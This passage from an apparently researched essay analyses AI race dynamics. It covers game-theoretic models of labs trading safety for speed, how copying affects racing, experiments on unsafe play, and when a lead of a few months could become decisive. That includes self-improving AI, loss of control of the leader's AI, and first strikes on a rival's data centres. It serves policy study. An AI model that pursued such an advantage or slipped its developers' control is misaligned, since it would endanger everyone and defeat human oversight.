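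The hazard externality disappears too. If one lab out of three does more research, the shared frontier moves a third as far as if all three had. The lab's benefit from finishing sooner and its loss from the added danger both shrink to a third, so it weighs them as it would under a common rule. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, and labs slow to the coordinated pace without an agreement. If only the contest were removed and each lab kept its own frontier, the hurdle would be 0.75%.

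Gan assumes that the only downside of research for a lab is its effect on the shared path. If labs had to pay for research, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, they would also be tempted to leave the work to each other, which should slow them further.

The result is the best theoretical support for the claim that diffusion weakens racing, but it needs diffusion that is complete and immediate. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

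- Findings come out with a lag. The lab that made them has a head start for that long, so part of the contest returns.
- Labs keep some research private, and private research gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

All three fit the present situation well. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, and companies use some models in-house before releasing them. Foreign rivals are the most awkward problem for policy. If American labs shared everything and slowed to a 69-month takeoff, a Chinese lab could take their findings, add its own private work and overtake them. Gan notes that publishing only to domestic labs would require some limit on foreign access.

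The model also covers only the danger from AI that its developers fail to control. Immediate publication would give the same capabilities to criminals and terrorists, and none of Gan's probabilities include what they might do.

### What partial diffusion might do

Gan doesn't model any speed of diffusion between none and complete, so the effects of intermediate speeds have to be inferred, for example through κ. If rivals can copy a new model soon after it appears, a month's head start may win fewer customers, which would mean a lower κ. With κ at half its baseline value, the racing hurdle falls from about 8.3% to 4.5%, research's share of computing power drops to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe is 49% instead of 75%. Labs would still be racing, since a common rule would cut the risk to 6%, but the race would last almost a year longer.

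Leaks could also raise κ. If copying keeps every product close to the best one, customers may switch over small differences, which would make a slight lead worth more. In the row for a contest twice as decisive, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%.

In the baseline, a six-month head start over two rivals who are level with each other raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. The chance rises to only 39% if the contest is half as decisive, and to 55% if it is twice as decisive. Whether diffusion calms the race or makes it worse depends on which of these cases better describes a market with fast copying, and that is an open empirical question.

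There is another reason to doubt that slow leaks reduce racing much. In Gan's model, the labs are level, and the reward for getting slightly ahead sets their pace. If rivals need several months to copy an advance, a one-month lead is unaffected. Copying would then limit how large a lead can become without reducing the reward for a small one. It would also limit how far a lab can fall behind, so a lab would lose less by slowing down a lot and relying on others' findings. Gan's formula includes neither effect.

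In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's rival sees its internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag lets the firm build a bigger lead before the rival can respond, so the firm gains more by breaking a joint slowdown. The incentive to race therefore depends on how soon rivals find out about an advance, as well as how soon they can copy it.

### How far to trust the numbers

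Gan assumes that labs race and then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain it. Gan takes the 50% research share as an input and sets κ to the value that makes labs choose that share. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after discounting and the hazard externality, not a measurement of how AI companies respond to competition. The fit also determines only the product of κ and π, so Gan has to assume the prize share, π, separately. If π is a quarter instead of a half and κ stays the same, racing labs use 8.4% of their computing power for research and the risk is 48.7%.

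The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A third target comes from the same example: risk falls to 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause and uses it to set the amount that safety researchers learn each month. The discount rate and the growth of computing power are assumptions too.

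The probability of catastrophe matters most. If it is 25% at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if Gan removes it second, and 44% on average. The fit fails if the probability is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month's delay avoids only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% that discounting and the hazard externality alone require. Labs would then put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

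This is a serious limitation, because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of the danger of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than theirs, since it assumes a takeoff at full speed. But someone who thinks the danger is around 10% can't use this model to argue that a lead that leaks would bring research below half of computing power. On that view, labs hurry mainly because they lose by waiting and much of the danger falls on others.

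The fit also fails when takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on 50%. Takeoffs that short are well within the range the AI Futures Project considers plausible. The prize still matters in such cases, since labs go straight to the 95% ceiling when κ is held at 0.075 and takeoff lasts nine or 12 months.

Finally, the labs in the model can't change course when they see who is ahead. A real lab with a comfortable lead might slow down, and one that has fallen behind might give up or take bigger risks. The model covers the incentive to pull away from evenly matched rivals, so it describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than the United States and China, where one side is already months ahead and the prize is partly military.

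### Whether copying takes away the prize

Leaks weaken the race only if they reduce what the winner gets. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) studies a case where an established company sells access to its model, and a competitor buys answers at the market price and trains a cheaper model on them. The distilled model is at least as good as the one the competitor could have built from costlier or poorer data. Distillation can lower the established company's earnings while making users better off. But the company is paid for the answers, and in one numerical example it slightly prefers a rival that distils to one that buys equally good data elsewhere at the same price.

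The original developer can also fight back. If it can detect distillation reliably, a large enough fine stops the practice completely. If it can't, it can drive the competitor out by releasing a small, cheap version of its own model, though this is profitable only when the release doesn't cost too much. Sen and colleagues keep the quality of the original model fixed throughout, so their result concerns the profit from an existing model. A company that earns less from each model might invest less in the next one, or might hurry to replace its current model before copies arrive.

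Even complete openness would leave firms some reasons to do research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that firms do original work partly to keep the skills they need to understand everyone else's. Copying also takes time, so whoever has an idea first can profit for a while. And a company may own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, such as a mining company that invents a better way to dig and owns ore deposits. Bostrom concludes that the effect of openness on the pace of research is unclear, but expects openness to make the final stages of a race closer, which would make it harder for any one developer to pause.

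AI companies have several assets of that kind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists distribution, customers' reluctance to switch, private data and the computing power to serve millions of people. Downloading a model's weights transfers none of these. In July 2026, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within days, and it had to pause new subscriptions.

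Stock prices in the days around that release followed the same pattern. Zhipu fell by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%, while Alphabet fell by 6.5% and Microsoft by 0.5%. The largest falls were at Chinese companies that mostly sell models and have little else to protect them. Company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came in the same days, so the figures are only suggestive.

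The leading companies' later growth is more relevant to racing. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and very low prices, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to many models, the four largest American labs' share of traffic fell from 64% to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026. But total traffic grew about a hundredfold, so use of the labs' closed models still rose nearly fortyfold.

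Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it and topped a widely used ranking. Google released new models as well. Taboga sees these launches as a competitive response, and thinks that cheaper models helped to expand the use of AI after R1. The timing is consistent with both links but doesn't prove them, and the shift to reasoning models and agents was also raising demand for computing power. American labs might have spent even more if nobody had been able to match them. Still, they didn't ease off after either R1 or Kimi K3, even though both were near-equal rivals with downloadable weights.

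## Whether a closer race makes developers less careful

Leaks bring followers closer to the leader and allow developers that could not have reached the frontier alone to join the race. When rivals are nearly level, skipping a few weeks of testing can decide who comes first. The spread of capabilities may therefore make developers less careful even while it makes each lead less valuable.

### Trading safety for speed

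*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race that several later papers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

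A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

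safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

A small µ means that the teams differ little in skill compared with what they can gain by skimping on safety, so a small cut in precautions is more likely to move a team ahead of its rivals. As µ approaches zero, teams stop taking precautions altogether. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 75% if µ halves, and to 80% if µ stays at 1 but there are five teams.

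Real developers know a fair amount about each other from benchmarks and public models. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to

leader's safety = Δ / e, again up to a maximum of 1.

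The units are easier to follow in months. If complete precautions would take 12 months, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5.

| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity, e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 | 75% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1 month | 0.25 | 67% |

Diffusion shortens the lead, which makes the leader less careful. It may also lower e, which measures how bad it is to come second, because the second team can copy the winner and share in the benefits. The leader becomes more careful only if e falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

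New entrants also shorten the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and µ is the range over which their capabilities are spread. If that range is 18 months, the average gap is six months with two teams and three months with five.

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. With µ at 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. Diffusion makes teams more alike, which corresponds to a lower µ, so the second pair of figures is more relevant.

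*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a deliberate way of lowering e, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If they pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, e falls by half and the leader's safety doubles, up to the maximum. If they value the donations only half as highly as their own profits, the leader's safety rises by half. A leak that spreads the winner's gains could have a similar effect, but firms can rely on a leak less than on a contract.

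The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. In it, one moment decides everything and safety is a single choice, so nobody learns how to make AI safer along the way.

### Openness and the option to pause

Bostrom (2017) applied this reasoning to openness. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a team that does this work in a close race may lose the lead to a less careful one. Precautions that reduce performance create the same problem. A developer far ahead could accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one for a while, but a developer with close rivals could not.

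The number of rivals also matters, because a single reckless developer is enough to cause harm. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one was willing would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

On the other side, Bostrom also argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. But that expectation has to be credible, and a lab that publishes everything today has not committed to sharing anything if it can return to secrecy at the critical stage.

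### More labs

Gan finds a similar effect in the model of racing labs. Each added lab raises the racing hurdle, which is the cut in hazard a lab requires before it will accept a month's delay (Proposition 2).

| Number of labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
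| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Most of the increase comes from labs competing for the commercial prize. An extra lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and this outweighs the prize becoming a smaller share of what all the labs together stand to gain. Each lab's safety research stays at 5% of its computing power throughout, so the added danger comes from labs going faster.

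The result weakens if each new lab adds its own hazard. Proposition 2 assumes that adding labs leaves total hazard unchanged, provided they all research at the same rate, so each lab in a larger industry contributes a smaller share. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four labs, so a fourth lab would slow the others slightly. The overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs, because there are more labs where something could go wrong.

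Gan also assumes that every new lab has as much computing power as the existing ones, which is unrealistic for a start-up that has downloaded open weights and owns few chips.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, avoid this problem by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

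They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

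Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it safer depends on the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can afford more safety work, but with more firms they make it more dangerous. Copying resembles extra resources in one way, since a firm that copies a result does not have to pay to discover it. By that analogy, leaks among two or three established labs could leave more money for safety, but leaks that bring in many new competitors would probably do the opposite.

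### What people do in a paid race

All of this is theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told them to act as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60%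 or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a game and predicts that competition does harm only in a middle range of risk. When the prize is large and close, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, that range is a 33% to 78% risk of a setback. Within it, everyone would be better off playing safe, but players who copy the most successful strategy still choose speed. Below 33%, speed is better even for the group, and above 78%, self-interest is enough to make players careful.

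The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. People in the 10% group played unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

The findings about rivalry are weaker evidence because they came from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the regression planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio was only about 1.3 for players who had just played safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs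 in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe than players who were ahead. This difference was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first-round choice, and then only just (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again than those who were ahead. The rules also gave players who were behind less reason to avoid risk, because a player who finished second could not suffer a setback.

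A paid game can show that people respond to a rival's recklessness even when neither player is especially fond of risk, but not how often a laboratory would skip a safety test. Labs have boards, regulators and reputations, and they make these decisions over months. States also have armies and intelligence services. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everybody. Most importantly for the argument about diffusion, every participant faced one rival under the same rules, so the experiment did not test whether a closer race or a larger field makes people less careful.

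*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players from two to five, but the players were language models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. The results are therefore a poor guide to what companies would do.

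### When lower stakes outweigh a tighter race

The two effects of diffusion come from leaks at different times. Leaks during the race let rivals catch up, which shortens the lead, while leaks of the winning system let the losers share its benefits, which makes coming second less bad. A developer could suffer the early leaks and still prevent the late ones, for example by keeping its most powerful model in-house. Its rivals would then be close behind, but the losers wouldn't share the winning system's benefits, and this combination is the most dangerous one in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

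When progress is shared fully and immediately, the labs in Gan's model slow down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that are exactly level take no precautions if they care at all who wins. The models differ in whether a developer can keep to itself the progress it makes by cutting corners. If that progress reaches everyone at once, cutting corners doesn't put the developer ahead, but if it stays private for even a few months, a level race rewards whoever takes the most risk.

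Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same tension between two states. The pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. But when the winner gains a smaller advantage, the prospect of a less severe catastrophe is enough for both to choose to pause.

The lower value of a lead is most likely to outweigh the pressure of a closer race when the prize is ordinary revenue, copies arrive quickly enough to take much of it away, and few new competitors enter. American AI companies don't clearly meet these conditions. They are close together, but use of their closed models kept growing strongly while open-weight rivals multiplied, so a lead still seems valuable. If diffusion cut an eight-month lead between the United States and China to four months, the loss from coming second would have to fall by more than half before the leader had reason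 to be more careful. A fall that large seems unlikely for a military advantage that a state could use within weeks, but more likely for economic benefits that would reach the other country a few months later anyway.

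## When a short lead can decide the outcome

A country only a few months ahead can still gain something permanent if it uses those months to do what its rival can't later undo. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive advantage, which sets the threshold at complete world domination. A lead can be valuable well short of that. Its value depends on what the leader does with it, how long that takes, and how much of the lead rivals erase by copying in the meantime.

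### A lead that grows by itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, two developers, whether companies or countries, can stay six months apart while the difference between their systems keeps widening.

Gan's model of the takeoff period shows how. On a scale from 0 to 100 (Gan's own runs from 0 to 1), the period begins at 0 and ends at 100, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader's progress is

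monthly progress = 1.235 × 2^(t/12) × 10^(F/100)

where t is the number of months since the start and F is the leader's capability. The middle term comes from growing computing power. The last term is the help that AI gives to research, which makes it ten times as fast at 100 as at 0. The equation gives these figures for a leader and for a follower that repeats the same path six months later:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
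|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 |

The gap grows twelvefold even though the lag never changes. The leader makes as much progress in the last three months as in the first 15.

Copying doesn't help the follower much here. In Gan's baseline, the follower does little research of its own and copies about 11% of the remaining gap each month. From the same starting point, it is about 65 points behind in month 18, compared with 71 without copying, and its lag has fallen from six months to about five. It copies more as the gap widens, but the leader pulls away even faster.

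The wide gap doesn't last unless the leader uses it. The follower in the table reaches 100 in month 24, and if progress levels off at that level, the two are equal again.

A country that leads for a while may still not finish first. Gan describes two countries that agree to pause for 36 months. The follower secretly breaks the agreement from the start, while the leader waits out the full pause. The follower catches up after 12 months, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. The leader restarts in month 36 with far more computing power than it had at the beginning and still finishes first, in month 39.6. By Gan's equations, the follower would have been ahead for about 26 months. That lead decides the outcome only if the follower can use it before either country finishes.

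This result depends on the follower's research being weak. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would finish in about month 20, long before the leader restarted.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how sharply AI research accelerates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models AI rapidly improving its own software. It estimates a chance of about 40% that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into four months or less, and about 10% that it would compress ten years into that time. In the first case, a country that entered the explosion four months before its rival could be three years ahead at today's rate of progress.

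Some acceleration has already happened. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. At double speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and it will equal more than that only if the speed-up keeps growing.

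In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue against treating AI as a race, and they doubt that a short lead in self-improvement will decide the outcome. They point out that returns usually diminish as a technology develops. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limits, and think American labs' competitors may be stronger in some of these. A follower could then start the same cycle of self-improvement later and catch up.

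It is also unclear whether secrets would leak faster or slower at that stage. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to stop once AI does the research, because no humans will know the secrets and no human spies will be able to get in. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, and describes the head start it would need as "Years definitely, months maybe". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident about security. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level means withstanding the best-resourced states, and doubt that a few months of work could get them to four or five. A spy who stole the weights of an automated researcher could run that researcher, though running many copies would still take chips.

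They also point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI. The faster AI improves itself, the more likely the leader is to lose control.

### When a head start becomes economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes an economic lead that the follower can't reverse. Sytsma models two countries or blocs of countries and assumes that AI can replace human workers in any job. The model tracks the gaps between the two sides in technology, hardware and deployment (how widely each side uses AI in its economy).

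The gaps reinforce each other. Better technology leads to wider deployment, which provides data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for the hardware that deployment needs. Copying and imitation, by contrast, help to narrow the gaps. The technology gap can also grow by itself if better AI speeds up AI research.

Without self-improving AI, and with plenty of hardware, the leader pulls away for good if

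learning × uptake > technology fade × deployment fade

Learning is how strongly deployment improves technology, and uptake is how strongly better technology raises deployment. The fades are the rates at which the gaps in technology and deployment would close if left alone. If both gaps close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so learning and uptake rates just above 0.2 each are enough to meet the condition. In practice, hardware tends to run short first, so dominance depends on whether the leader turns its extra income into chips and data centres quickly enough.

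Nobody knows these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The leader had an extra advantage in all three areas for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which it faded. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

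| Length of head start | Gap eventually closes | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but has almost no effect on whether the gap closes, which depends on the feedback. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-improving AI, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and they took longer.

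The percentages shouldn't be read as odds. Sytsma let the technology gap's own growth rate vary evenly from −30% to +50% a year, so more than 60% of the runs had self-improving AI from the outset. Roughly 78% of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Whether a short head start leads to economic dominance therefore depends mostly on whether AI improves itself, which the study takes as an input.

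Copying is also slow in this model. The technology gap closes at 30% a year at most, so it takes more than two years to halve. Gan's baseline rate of about 11% a month is roughly four times as fast. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Sytsma's covers technology across an economy and Gan's comes from a scenario about the AI frontier. But anyone who thinks AI advances leak within months should expect dominance less often than the table shows.

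Sytsma also simulated a follower that responds when the leader's income reaches five times its own. Strong measures to hold back the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the runs with it. The study leaves out loss of control, misuse and alliances against the leader. Sytsma also says that economic dominance doesn't by itself let a country coerce others.

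*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the economic argument without relying on a head start of some months. After AGI, output can buy more AI and robot workers, which produce more output, so a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. If growth rates are proportional to size and two economies start at 60 and 40, the smaller one reaches only 100 by the time the larger one has grown tenfold to 600.

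If all the other countries trade with each other, though, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could pass half if the country leads on AI, but finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries would copy the technology. American AI companies would earn a lot by directing workers in, say, German factories, and the robots built there would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

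### Using a capability before rivals have it

Some uses of AI need a much shorter lead. A state whose AI finds many software weaknesses before defenders do could break into a rival's networks before those weaknesses are fixed. It needs a lead longer than the time it takes to put the capability into service, which Anthropic says is a matter of weeks. If it takes six weeks, a state six months ahead has about four and a half months when only it can use the capability.

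Diffusion shortens that window directly. If the lead falls to two months, about two weeks of it are left. A leader can also reveal what works without publishing its methods. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. As Arbel and Tokson recount, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

The leader can also use the time before rivals catch up to strengthen defences. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Fixes to widely used software also protect the leader's rivals, and they remove weaknesses that the leader might have attacked.

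An attack also uses up the security holes it exploits, because victims look for them and close them. A large break-in could do lasting damage and still leave the rival able to rebuild and retaliate. To be decisive, a first attack would have to do something like cripple the rival's AI programme or its ability to strike back.

A leader that believed it could do this would have a strong reason to act at once, and its rival would have a reason to act first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. Beijing might then consider strikes on American data centres.

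### Setting terms while ahead

A leading country might also use its lead to set technical standards, win export markets and negotiate from a stronger position. These advantages take longer to gain, because other governments have to agree to rules and customers have to build AI into their work.

In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Washington has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead gives democracies time to write the rules for AI, and it attracts allies who strengthen it further. Most of the world runs on American AI in this scenario, and the United States has more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

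In the other scenario, the US government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China deploys its models faster than the US does, both at home and in its armed forces, and sells cheap, good-enough systems abroad, particularly to poorer countries. The US lead is then too short for it to set the rules.

Anthropic's case that a longer lead is attainable rests mainly on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is good evidence of a hardware gap but weaker evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which also depends on how far controls can stop smuggling, remote computing and distillation. Anthropic doesn't put a probability on success. It also leaves out scenarios that would complicate its case, such as China catching up even though Washington tightens controls,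 or both countries slowing down.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It asks the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, help stop them from copying its models, and promote American AI abroad. All three would help Anthropic sell more. That is a reason to want independent evidence for the 12-to-24-month figure, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Other writers doubt that the best model wins the market. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argues that the United States could build the most advanced systems and still lose global customers, because power goes to those whose systems are most reliable, most widely adopted and most built into business and government. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, interviewed for Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), finds that in earlier technological revolutions countries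 gained more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it. If that holds for AI, a lead of a few months at the frontier gives little influence over standards or markets, especially when rivals offer cheaper copies that are nearly as good.

### Turning a lead into power

Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that AI competition has no finish line. In their view, a country can win a military AI race in any lasting sense only by permanently disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to make it submit. Otherwise the rival would keep working and eventually get the same weapons. They think American officials should say so publicly if this is what those officials mean by winning.

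Anthropic agrees that the contest for advantage has no finish line. The disagreement is about how much an advantage is worth while the contest continues. Sytsma's results also suggest a peaceful exception to Arbel and Tokson's rule, since one bloc could become so much richer that the other stops being a serious competitor. But this would take about a decade even with self-improving AI, giving the other bloc plenty of time to respond.

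To win militarily, the leader also has to turn its software into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been slow. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate of weeks, because a government can install a new hacking or targeting system in weeks but needs years to build factories. In that time, a follower seven or eight months behind would have the same software.

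Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers and AI-directed attacks can't easily disable them. A country with far better AI could still lose its cities in a war. Even a country with a large advantage might not use it to disable a rival, as the United States did not use its atomic monopoly after 1945 to disable the Soviet Union.

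Superintelligence is the hardest case for this objection. Arbel and Tokson accept that it might give a country insights and capabilities that no human could counter. They answer that it would be reckless to deploy such a system before anyone can align it reliably. That is a strong reason not to race for superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a lead in it would be worth little.

### What makes a lead of months decisive

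A lead of a few months between countries is most likely to be decisive if all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Can outsiders see it coming? |
|---|---|
| AI research keeps accelerating, or one new capability is powerful enough by itself | Partly, from research speed inside companies and tests of new models |
| Rivals can't copy the advance before the leader uses it | Partly, from public lags, though not for models that companies keep in-house |
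| The leader can put the advance to use within its lead | Fairly well if it needs factories, poorly if it needs only software |
| The rival can't retaliate, recover or strike first | Its weapons are partly visible, but not whether AI could disable them |
| The leader controls its AI and is willing to use the advantage | Hardly at all |

Acceleration is the easiest of these to measure. Anthropic's published threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, and concludes from the public version that the company has probably crossed the threshold already. Earlier signs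 include AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast the automation of coding.

Sytsma suggests watching how fast countries deploy AI, how much of their income they spend on hardware, and how much their models improve through use. These measures can help detect slow economic dominance, which leaves time to react, but they would give less warning of an intelligence explosion. Much of the evidence for an explosion is inside a few companies, and METR needed unusually deep access to one of them to produce even an estimate as wide as 1.3 to three times.

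The hardest condition to observe is whether a first strike using AI would leave a nuclear-armed rival unable to retaliate. Exercises and simulations can test parts of the plan, but a government would have to attack to learn whether the whole plan worked.

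## Spending a lead on safety

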